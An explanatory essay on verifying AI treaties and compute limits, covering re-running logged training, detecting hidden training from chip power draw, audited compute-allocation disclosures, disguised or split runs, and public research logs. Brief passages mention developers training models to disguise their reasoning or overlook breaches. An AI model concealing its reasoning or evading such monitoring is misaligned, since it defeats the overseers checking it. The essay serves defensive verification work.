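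Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then looked for less compute-intensive ways to check a training transcript, the record of the data, code and checkpoints behind a model. A model fits examples unusually well just after training on them, so each checkpoint should show traces of the data that the transcript lists for that moment. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that these traces do not rule out additional data, so this kind of test detects additions poorly. An agreement that banned certain kinds of training would need to detect exactly these additions.

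Repeating the computation is a stricter test, but it may not give quite the same numbers even if the developer was honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips divide long sums into many parts and may combine them in different orders. If the verifier tolerates the resulting differences, a cheater can hide changes that are equally small.

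Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether verifying inference requires allowing for small numerical differences between runs. The tests used standard software on several types of Nvidia chip. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format, arrangement across chips and batch size (how many requests the chips process together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from an operation in which parts of a chip add to the same total in no fixed order, which Cankaya traced to particular software for models stored in a compressed format.

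Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts how an AI chip will round. In one test on a model with four billion weights, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check a computation without owning the same kind of chip. Rounding can also help reveal undeclared extra work in a batch, because that work will often change the last digits of the answers. The checking takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 randomly chosen requests a day to a large model would take about three high-end processors counting only the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of imitating an AI chip.

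These experiments covered only inference. In training, chips also have to calculate changes to the weights, and the software for this step uses the racing sums more often. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that frontier companies already prefer them. A commenter on Cankaya's *System overview* draft objected that making every training run, custom program and data pipeline exactly repeatable would be an enormous job, and that the burden would push serious work onto unmonitored chips. After discussing it with Cankaya, the commenter conceded the point about inference but not about training. Cankaya told another reader that it probably makes sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. This is a significant concession because the argument about open logs mainly concerns illegal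 training runs.

Liu and Sharma provide the best evidence on training itself. Their software fingerprints the weights, the data and the optimiser's state (the running record that steers changes to the weights) at every step, and reruns randomly chosen steps to check them. To fingerprint the weights quickly, it combines them into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. A false update that left these numbers unchanged would have to alter many weights at once, which would make it easier to detect by rerunning the step. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to the running time and 11% to memory use. If the verifier can see the training data, the method can also show that a particular item was not used in that run, although the developer could still have used it in another.

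A frontier model with a trillion weights would be 500 times larger than the largest model in these tests. The fast version of the method also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a leaderboard, the case Liu and Sharma had in mind, but an intelligence agency would have far more resources to attack the program.

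At frontier scale, the amount of computation needed for re-running depends on how finely the owner divides the record. The trillion-weight model described at the start needed $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. If its log has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 300 of them, the sealed facility has to redo 3% of the original training, which would occupy about 3,500 H100s for a month. With a million segments, 300 checks would need only 35 H100s for a month, but the owner would have to store a million checkpoints of four terabytes each. Storing them would cost about €71 million at the price per disk that Cankaya and colleagues use, compared with €0.7 million for 10,000 checkpoints. Finer segments also make it easier for the owner to confine a false entry to a very small share of the record.

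A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed facility unnecessary, because the owner could prove cryptographically that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the model or the data. The draft cites a system that took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, which is fast enough for occasional checks on inference. For training, Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent analyses describe these proofs as promising but still impractical at frontier scale, and that rules on training compute rely on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training.

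### Catching hidden training by its power draw

A verifier that cannot yet re-run training could still check that chips declared for inference are not being used for training. A chip's power draw varies with its workload, and in 2026 several teams tested whether this variation can be used to detect training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from chips' own sensors to detect hidden training. The data covered 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. Accuracy averaged about 98%, but detection fell to 43% for the hardest disguise. The chips' owner also controls the software that sends the readings to the verifier, and could falsify them.

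Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around a chip's power cable. Their software learned to tell training, inference and other work apart from 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. It was 97% accurate on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had not encountered that type before. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%.

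Software that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded only permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test chip was also busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so the test gives little idea of the false-alarm rate on a busy chip.

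Kimpson also found that the method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the owner trains a model while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor may later miss hidden training. The verifier would have to supervise the recording, repeat it on different days, and regularly test the monitor on known training runs. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

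These two experiments with external probes each used a single Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. The evidence for whole data centres so far comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of a building's power meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

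The extra compute needed to disguise a training run could deter some cheating even when the disguise works. Under a 50% safety tax, a cheater gains a factor of 1.5 in compute by avoiding the tax. If hiding the run takes at least 1.93 times the compute, the cheater ends up worse off than if it had complied. Under a 900% tax, the gain is a factor of 10, so the cheater would still come out well ahead.

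Any method that relies on telling training from inference may also become less useful. Reinforcement learning already makes the two harder to distinguish, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the problem could grow as their computing patterns converge.

### Cost and readiness

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The target in the *System overview* draft is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million worth of disks, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

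As of their June 2026 paper, nobody had built that device. Its parts have precedents, since stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading and other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. But the full combination still needs testing by people trying to defeat it. The design also covers only the links between a data centre and the outside world. To observe training directly, taps would have to sample the much faster connections between chips, and Amodo is still studying whether optical splitters work reliably there. Training spread over several data centres would be even harder to monitor, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data and are difficult to guard.

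The field is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. A May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems more generally drew over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Much of the work on taps and exact re-runs comes from Cankaya and a few collaborators, so it has had little independent testing.

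Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably get around the technical methods until research progressed substantially. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews were closer to ready, but were unsure how well they would work. An engineer who knows a log entry is false can expose it without any new equipment.

Experiments since then support more confidence in inference logs than in training logs. Nobody has yet shown that a verifier can confirm the log of an entire frontier training run when a state is determined to falsify it. A system that caught only one false record in four might still deter a cheater facing the 20% threshold from the earlier example, provided the cheater could not predict which ones it would miss.

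## Recognising forbidden work recorded as permitted work

A reader with a complete and accurate run log still has to decide whether the rules allow the work it describes. Adding up the logged compute may be enough to check a compute limit. But some rules depend on a job's purpose, which is much harder to tell from a log than the job's size. A disguised run is forbidden work that a party does on monitored chips and records as permitted work. Its log entry can be correct about the code, the chips and the hours, and misleading only in the category the party chose.

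### An account of all a company's computing

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", which are regular reports by AI companies on how they use their compute, checked by independent auditors. These are meant to let a company show that it has shifted compute away from "capabilities" work, meaning work that makes AI more capable. An international agreement would need similar reports that hold up against cheating by states as well as companies.

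Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, divide the process into four steps.

1. The company logs every job. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research, it also names the job's owner, code and datasets, and links the job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn. For inference, it gives the account that sent the request, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer has a no-retention arrangement. Monitoring software gets its own entries, linked to the jobs it watched.

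2. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and estimates how much compute sat idle. AI systems and people share the sorting.

3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which it draws at random in proportion to the compute they used.

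4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The proposal illustrates the result with two hypothetical disclosures from one company, the first when it has not slowed down and the second after it has moved compute elsewhere.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results then used in training | 2% | 1% |
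| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first and third rows together make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%.

The United Nations brief on verification lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. That is plausible for the amount, and the experiments on power draw give some hope for telling training from inference. Telling work in the first row from work in the fifth is harder, because two research jobs can use the same chips, the same software and similar data for different purposes.

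### Why a rule about safeguards needs the same account

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that verifying compliance with nearly every rule like "monitor your AI agents" or "do not use neuralese" requires accounting for all of a company's compute. Otherwise, a company could apply the safeguard on the chips that the inspector sees and leave it out on the others. Auditors therefore have to verify both that the visible compute follows the declared allocation and that no other compute exists outside their view.

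A safeguard rule also has to specify what happens when a developer fails to meet it. If the developer must stop training, auditors have to confirm that training has stopped at all of its data centres. Lifland concludes that only the most extreme policies, such as switching the chips off, could do without the account.

Other proposals also face the classification problem. A "deployment lag" would let a company use only older models, say nine months old, to help with its AI research. To enforce the lag, an auditor would have to decide whether a newer model's work inside the company counts as AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The Institute for Progress wants to specify which automated research activities pose severe risks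 and move resources away from them once they cross a threshold, which also requires someone to classify the activities.

Lifland adds a reason for logging small experiments as well as large training runs. If an agreement delays only the large runs, researchers can keep finding better algorithms and accumulate unused improvements. These could produce a sudden jump when the next large run is approved, or a rival could steal them in the meantime. But the purpose of small experiments is also the hardest to judge. If an agreement relies on the account for all its rules, misclassifying these experiments can weaken every rule.

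### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to get around it. They identify seven kinds of attack on the path from the chips to the published totals, five at the logging stage and two where the company classifies and weighs its jobs. They worry most about companies using outside compute and putting capabilities work in the wrong category, both of which can happen without an explicit lie. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure.

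That figure is an estimate for a scheme that was still a proposal when Larsen and Dean (2026) published it, so it isn't based on real audits. It also depends on companies and auditors adopting the extra measures. In their post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean explained that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail". The 6% is best read as a target for auditors, which may or may not be good enough.

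Suppose the error is 6% of all the compute a large developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a developer with exactly a million, 6% is 60,000. At the rate used earlier, $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for each chip, these could perform

$$60{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{26}$$

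operations in a year. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates of the compute behind two well-known OpenAI models and lists the thresholds at which existing laws begin to apply. The table compares them with the 60,000 chips.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 60,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 5 days |
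| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 10 days |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 32 days |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 48 days |
| The example run used earlier | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 16 months |

A developer could therefore fit a training run the size of GPT-4's within the margin of error of a single two-week report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's specified speed as 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, about five times the rate assumed here. Real training is much slower than the specification, but a developer that trained in eight-bit numbers could still finish sooner than the table suggests.

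The error also grows with the company's spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, so 6% would be almost $600 million a quarter. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, 6% of next year's budget will buy about four times as much compute, and more if chips improve.

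How much this error matters depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. A cheater that exploited the whole error would use 21%. If the speed of progress again varies with the square root of compute, a company that cut its capabilities share from 66% to 15% would move at 48% of its former speed, and the cheater would move at 56%. The cheater would gain an advantage, but the cap would still slow it considerably. But if the rule banned any unapproved run above $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the same 6% of compute would be enough for about 75 breaches a year.

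The amounts are larger between states. For a party with 20 million monitored chips, 6% is 1.2 million, more than twice the 500,000 in Plan A's fictional covert project. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking totals, such as the shares of training and inference, would be enough between rival states. These figures support that doubt for any rule about single runs.

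Some of the error would come from quantities that look easy to measure. In the example, 7% of the company's compute is idle, which is more than the 6%. The idle chips include spares, broken machines and new racks that have not started work. A false claim that chips are idle should be among the easier ones to catch, because a busy chip draws more power. How to convert different chips into a common unit is harder to settle. A new chip might be worth two H100s for training and three for inference, so the choice of ratio changes the reported split even if nobody alters an entry.

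### Safety research that also makes models more capable

Safety researchers who wanted AI systems to do what people intend did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The method also became a basic step in turning language models into commercial chatbots. An auditor reading the logs of the early experiments could have correctly classified the work as either safety research or capabilities research.

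Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar view. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies reframe their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. Since the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss capabilities work.

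The simplest definition that meets their conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it because it would leave companies no compute for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If their own definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

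Auditors can also count too much work as capabilities work. Suppose a company under a 15% cap wants to use 5% of its compute to train models to be more honest. If the auditors count this as capabilities work, it uses up a third of the company's allowance. The cap would then discourage some of the most useful safety research, particularly on the company's best models.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a cap, because mislabelling a tiny job barely changes the total, but it would be a mistake for bans. Changing what a grader sees during reinforcement learning takes almost no extra compute, yet it can break the rule against training pressure on written reasoning.

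The random descriptions in the third step would catch some mislabelled projects. If one project took a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities research category, 30 draws would have about a 96% chance of including it. For a project that took a hundredth, the chance falls to 26%. That smaller project would occupy 1,100 of the million chips in the second example disclosure. Even if the draw includes a mislabelled project, somebody has to recognise it from a description that the company probably wrote.

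The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a way to avoid much of the sorting of forbidden work from permitted work. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute, eventually about 25%, to safety research whose code and results it publishes. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published them. A company that used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

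Publishing safety research would not completely separate it from capabilities research. In its forecasts, the group assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5% to them directly. Researchers might also avoid testing their ideas on the company's best code, to keep it from leaking, which would make the published work less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and would let auditors approve exceptions to publication for secrets such as a model's architecture.

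### Large runs recorded as small experiments

A developer could record one large run as many smaller jobs, each too small to attract attention. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer to stay below the anti-money-laundering reporting limit. It describes three general forms: running the parts one after another, spreading them across accounts or providers at the same time, and disguising the work as something other than AI training.

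They conclude that detection is probably feasible, assuming that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training and that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. They also assume that those providers know their customers, record each job's hardware and network traffic, and share information about large jobs. They would count detection as a success even if developers could still cheat, as long as evasion took three years or more, because the cheater's model would be out of date by then.

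The kind of log Dean and Larsen propose would contain much of the information needed for this method, since it links each research job to the jobs it started. An auditor could add up the operations in a family of related jobs and compare the total with the limit. A thousand entries of $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations would each fall under the EU's threshold, but together they would equal the $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ run used as an example throughout.

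For a treaty, the weak assumption is that the provider is independent of the party being checked. A cloud company that rents out chips usually gains little by helping a customer evade a rule, but a state that runs its own data centres writes the records itself. The recorded links between jobs therefore need the same protection against falsification as every other entry.

A harder case arises when every entry is honest. Ordinary research consists of thousands of small experiments, and their total compute may exceed the limit for a single run without producing any one large model. Suppose a developer trains 500 small models, keeps the best ideas from each and later builds one efficient model that stays under the limit. The developer has complied with a rule that limits individual runs, even though the work as a whole used a great deal of compute, and no checkpoint connects the experiments to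 the final model. A cap on total capabilities compute would count all the experiments, however the developer divided them into entries.

### Conversations that later become training data

When a customer asks a model for help with a program, the company records the job as ordinary inference. If it later trains a new model on the conversation, the same compute has also contributed to capabilities. Nobody could have classified the job correctly on the day it ran, so the company has to add a later entry that refers back to the first one, and it may need to correct totals it has already published.

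Dean and Larsen address this with a log field that records whether inference feeds into training. Its "trained on" category includes conversations that the company paraphrases first. Auditors would still struggle to trace a paraphrased conversation to its source. For customers who do not allow the company to keep their data, the log contains no transcript to compare.

The problem grows as an agreement succeeds, because a slowdown that moves compute from research to serving customers puts more of it in the category where this kind of misreporting would occur. In the first example disclosure, serving customers takes up 21% of the compute, counting the part used for training. After the reallocation, it takes up 52%. If a company secretly used a tenth of that for training data, that would be about 5% of all its compute, a third of what a 15% cap allows.

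In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies agree not to train on customer data at all and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. This would also stop a friendly customer from doing part of a developer's work and handing back the results. An auditor would only have to look for such data in the training sets, without working out how much compute had produced it. The prohibition would be easier to apply than a percentage, but companies would lose a legitimate way to learn from their customers.

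### Precise rules and broad principles

Sometimes the two sides agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about whether the run was legal, as they might have over Astra's looped layers. Better monitoring does not help then, because the outcome depends on how the parties wrote the rule.

A precise rule leaves the least room for dispute, but developers can exploit whatever it does not cover. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. An auditor could compare the loss recorded in the training log with the limit. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit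 on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, so a developer that had reached the limit could put far more compute into that stage and might get a much more capable model without breaking the rule.

A broad principle would cover that case. The AI Futures Project imagines a rule barring a company from creating more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors with access to its systems. The group thinks a well-run version would be the best of the policies it considered, partly because it would reward companies for accepting a safety tax. A company that switched to a safer algorithm needing ten times as much compute would lower its assessed risk, whereas under a cap on compute it would get no credit for the switch and would fall behind.

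The group also explains why such a rule is fragile. If a bribed official ignores a breach of a compute cap, anyone can find it by comparing the cap with the records, but nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement is biased. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) similarly criticises rules that require a company to convince auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects confusing and controversial decisions that give way under pressure and leave companies with a stamp of approval. Rival states would also suspect each other's assessors of working for their governments.

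Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that full openness would make broad principles more workable. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, evaluators had to explain to companies how each question related to risk. They could ask whether a model used neuralese, but could not ask for a detailed description of the training process. If outsiders could see all the research, they would not need to guess in advance which facts would matter, and the parties would not have to specify every edge case of every rule. If a company violated the spirit of a vague principle, informed outsiders, including its competitors, could object immediately.

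This is a good argument about discovering problems but a weaker one about proving breaches, because a vague rule lets anyone turn an anomaly into an accusation. Suppose a party logs ten million jobs a year and one in 10,000 looks odd enough for someone to complain. That makes 1,000 complaints a year. Under a compute limit, verifiers could dismiss most of them with simple arithmetic. Under a principle such as "no research that weakens human control", experts would have to debate each one, and the accused party could respond with complaints of its own. A real breach would be one dispute among a thousand, and the share of detections that lead to proof would fall.

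Cotra's argument also assumes that people already agree that some practice is dangerous. Openness may help them reach that agreement, but the Astra dispute suggests that this can take time even among specialists in one country. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects that the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system of third-party auditing. Fewer people would then see each unusual case, and the parties would need to write their rules more precisely.

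The parties could combine principles with precise rules. If one party appeared to violate a principle, the others would be entitled to an explanation and could write a new precise rule in response, but only a breach of a precise rule would bring a penalty. Plan A has a somewhat similar process, in which governments discuss research they see and dislike, and may agree to ban it. Before the parties sign, experts from each side could separately classify the same few hundred real jobs and count how often they disagree, which would show negotiators which definitions need more work. The disadvantage of penalising only breaches of precise rules is that whoever first uses a dangerous new method faces no penalty, because no precise rule covers it yet. The parties can tolerate this if the method becomes dangerous only after many runs, but if the first run could do serious harm, they would have to require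 approval before it starts.

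## Why many outside analysts make a secret run harder to hide

Official auditors might have an accurate log of a forbidden run and still fail to recognise the run as forbidden, because they have millions of other jobs to check and the cheater knows roughly how the auditors work. Total research transparency would let outsiders search the same log. How much harder this makes cheating depends on how much the outsiders could see and whether they would notice things the auditors had missed.

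### What Plan A would publish

The plan has two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres serve customers and may run only approved models. Anyone can send them a request, but only verified model output may leave. Research data centres host training runs and experiments, and the openness applies to these. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says that people's conversations with ChatGPT should stay private.

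Companies would still own the research data centres, with several companies sharing each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to help make sure that every company's computers recorded their work. The records would go into three databases with different access rules.

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Model weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), some datasets and some training settings | No person, inside or outside the company |
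| Internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems | People on the site directly, and everyone else through queries |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, including researchers' commands and the public's queries | Everyone |

An academic with a suspicion could request a record from the internal database, or have an AI system search it and write a short report. The answer would then appear in the public database.

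The plan caps outgoing information at about one megabyte per second, mainly to stop anyone from smuggling out model weights. The cap would not be enough alone, since a one-terabyte model could get out in under 12 days if it used all the bandwidth. But a smuggler who bought 1% of the bandwidth would need more than three years, and every byte would also appear in the public copy.

A continuous auction would decide whose requests use the line. Code and loss curves are small enough to send easily, and a curve with 100,000 points would take less than a second. Written reasoning takes up much more space. The figures from Cankaya and colleagues given earlier imply that 200,000 busy chips produce about 400 million tokens a second, or roughly 1.6 gigabytes of text. If research chips worked at that rate, only about 1/1,600 of the text could be sent out. Outsiders would therefore depend on AI systems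 that search the internal database on site and send out summaries. To check a summary, outsiders could also request a few of the raw records behind it.

The winning bidder in the auction pays for an answer that everyone gets, so a university might wait for someone else to buy it. A cheater could also bid for the line and fill it with harmless data, although this would be expensive and obvious. Reserving part of the line for analysts who cannot afford to bid would reduce both problems.

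Anyone could also buy compute inside the research data centres and use it with the same access as a frontier company's own researchers. Outsiders could run experiments on a model's intermediate checkpoints without seeing the weights. Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this would include fine-tuning (training a model a little further). Someone who suspected that a developer had taught a model to disguise its reasoning could test the checkpoints from before and after the suspicious stage of training.

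### More people and more methods

The formula for random samples also applies to analysts. Suppose each analyst independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular breach. The chance that at least one notices it is about 10% with ten analysts and about 95% with 300. Only 23 analysts are needed to pass the 20% threshold from the earlier example.

Some breaches may leave no trace that any outsider could recognise. If $b$ is the share of such breaches, $q$ is each analyst's chance of noticing one of the others, and $n$ is the number of analysts, the chance of detection is

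$$P = (1-b)\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)$$

| Analysts | Chance of detection if every breach leaves a trace | Chance if 40% leave none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 50 | 39% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 57% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 60% |

With 40% of breaches invisible, no number of analysts can raise the chance of detection above 60%. Going from 300 analysts to 3,000 adds only three percentage points. Halving the invisible share, by publishing more or finding better methods, would add 19 points with the original 300 analysts.

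The table's figures also depend on the analysts working independently, and many would not. Suppose 300 people use the same program, which detects 30% of disguised runs. Together they still catch 30%, because they all miss the same runs. Five people using five unrelated programs, each with the same detection rate, would catch 83%. People with different training are likely to use different methods. A chip engineer might see that a job took too long for its stated purpose, while a former employee of a rival might recognise a banned algorithm under a new name.

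Cotra's work offers some evidence that fresh readers help. For months, only a small group at METR could see everything companies had submitted for its Frontier Risk Report. One exercise depended on a single employee, who spent three weeks hiding its progress from his manager. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, they raised many considerations it had not thought of. This is an anecdote from someone who favours openness, but it concerns the kind of evidence that auditors of an AI agreement would have to interpret.

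### Tests that a cheater cannot rehearse

A party that knows the auditors' tests can run them itself and adjust its disguise until the forbidden training run passes. Once the run passes every test, the chance of detection may be close to zero, even if the same tests work well on an unprepared party.

Now suppose outsiders run another 100 tests and the cheater foresees 90 of them. If each of the other ten has a 3% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one will is 26%, which is above the 20% threshold. The cheater also has to choose its disguise without knowing how many tests it has failed to foresee.

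Disguising a secret run against more tests could also take more compute. If each test multiplied the compute needed by 1.2, ten tests would require about six times as much. Only the largest safety taxes would then be worth evading.

A government could still partly predict what outside analysts will look for by studying years of their queries, which Plan A's public database would record. It could also have AI systems invent thousands of plausible tests and practise against them. Analysts could remain somewhat unpredictable by requesting broad sets of records, examining them on their own computers and publishing their methods only afterwards. A cheating government could then disguise its next run better, but it could not change the record of the last run if it had already handed over a commitment.

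Surprise matters much less for a run that a party records accurately and intends to defend as legal.

### Old logs and new tools

A published log stays available after the run ends. At one megabyte a second, a year of outgoing data is about 32 terabytes and would fit on a few hard disks. Universities, rival companies and foreign governments could each keep a complete copy, so nobody could withdraw an embarrassing record. The internal database would be far too large to copy this way, so the agreement would have to specify how long data centres must keep it.

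A cheater therefore has to worry about tests that nobody has invented yet. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new tool will expose an old run, the chance over ten years is about 40%. This already happens inside companies. OpenAI used a new system to search past training runs and found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought.

Late exposure is a weaker deterrent for a government that expects its forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage quickly. If it looks only two years ahead, the same tools add about ten percentage points to its estimate of the risk of being caught. An executive who could face prosecution in the eighth year has more reason to worry about late exposure.

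### Rival companies and AI systems as readers

Rival companies have the skills to recognise a breach and would gain from reporting it. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives of any outsiders. There would also be more of these researchers under Plan A, because dozens of companies catch up to the frontier in the AI Futures Project's story.

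The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its transparency plan that these companies would all still be biased against rules that restrict the whole industry. They might report a competitor's secret run but keep quiet about a shortcut they all use. A company might also be afraid to expose a project run by its own government, so the most useful rivals would often be foreign ones. In the story's dispute over continual learning, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the Chinese result. The Chinese company was not trying to hide it, though, so the episode does not show how well they would detect a result that was disguised.

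*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work. It adds that network taps would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see if it wants to. Bribing or threatening a few officials would then be a much less reliable way to hide a breach.

AI systems could do most of the reading. Suppose a party logs ten million jobs a year, with a 5,000-token record for each. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, an AI system could read every record for $50,000, which a university department could afford. Investigating what it found would cost more.

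A thousand copies of one AI model have nearly the same blind spots, so they should count as little more than one analyst. The model's developer might also be the company under suspicion. If it had trained the model to overlook the developer's breaches, everyone who relied on that model would miss them. Analysts would need to compare results from several developers' models, including some from the other country.

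### The public log behind web certificates

The web has used public logs to catch misconduct for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file used to verify its identity. Certificate authorities issue these files, and if one makes a mistake or hackers take it over, criminals may be able to impersonate the bank. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

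This attack helped lead to Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs that can only be added to, and many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Website owners and others can search the logs for false certificates, though the logs do not stop anyone from issuing one.

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A pre-certificate is the version that an authority logs before issuing the final certificate. Google found it through the Certificate Transparency logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015). According to EFF, a digital rights group, this was the first such discovery made through the logs.

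Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work", as Sleevi wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). After a second audit, Symantec announced another 164, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first report had covered less than 1% of the total.

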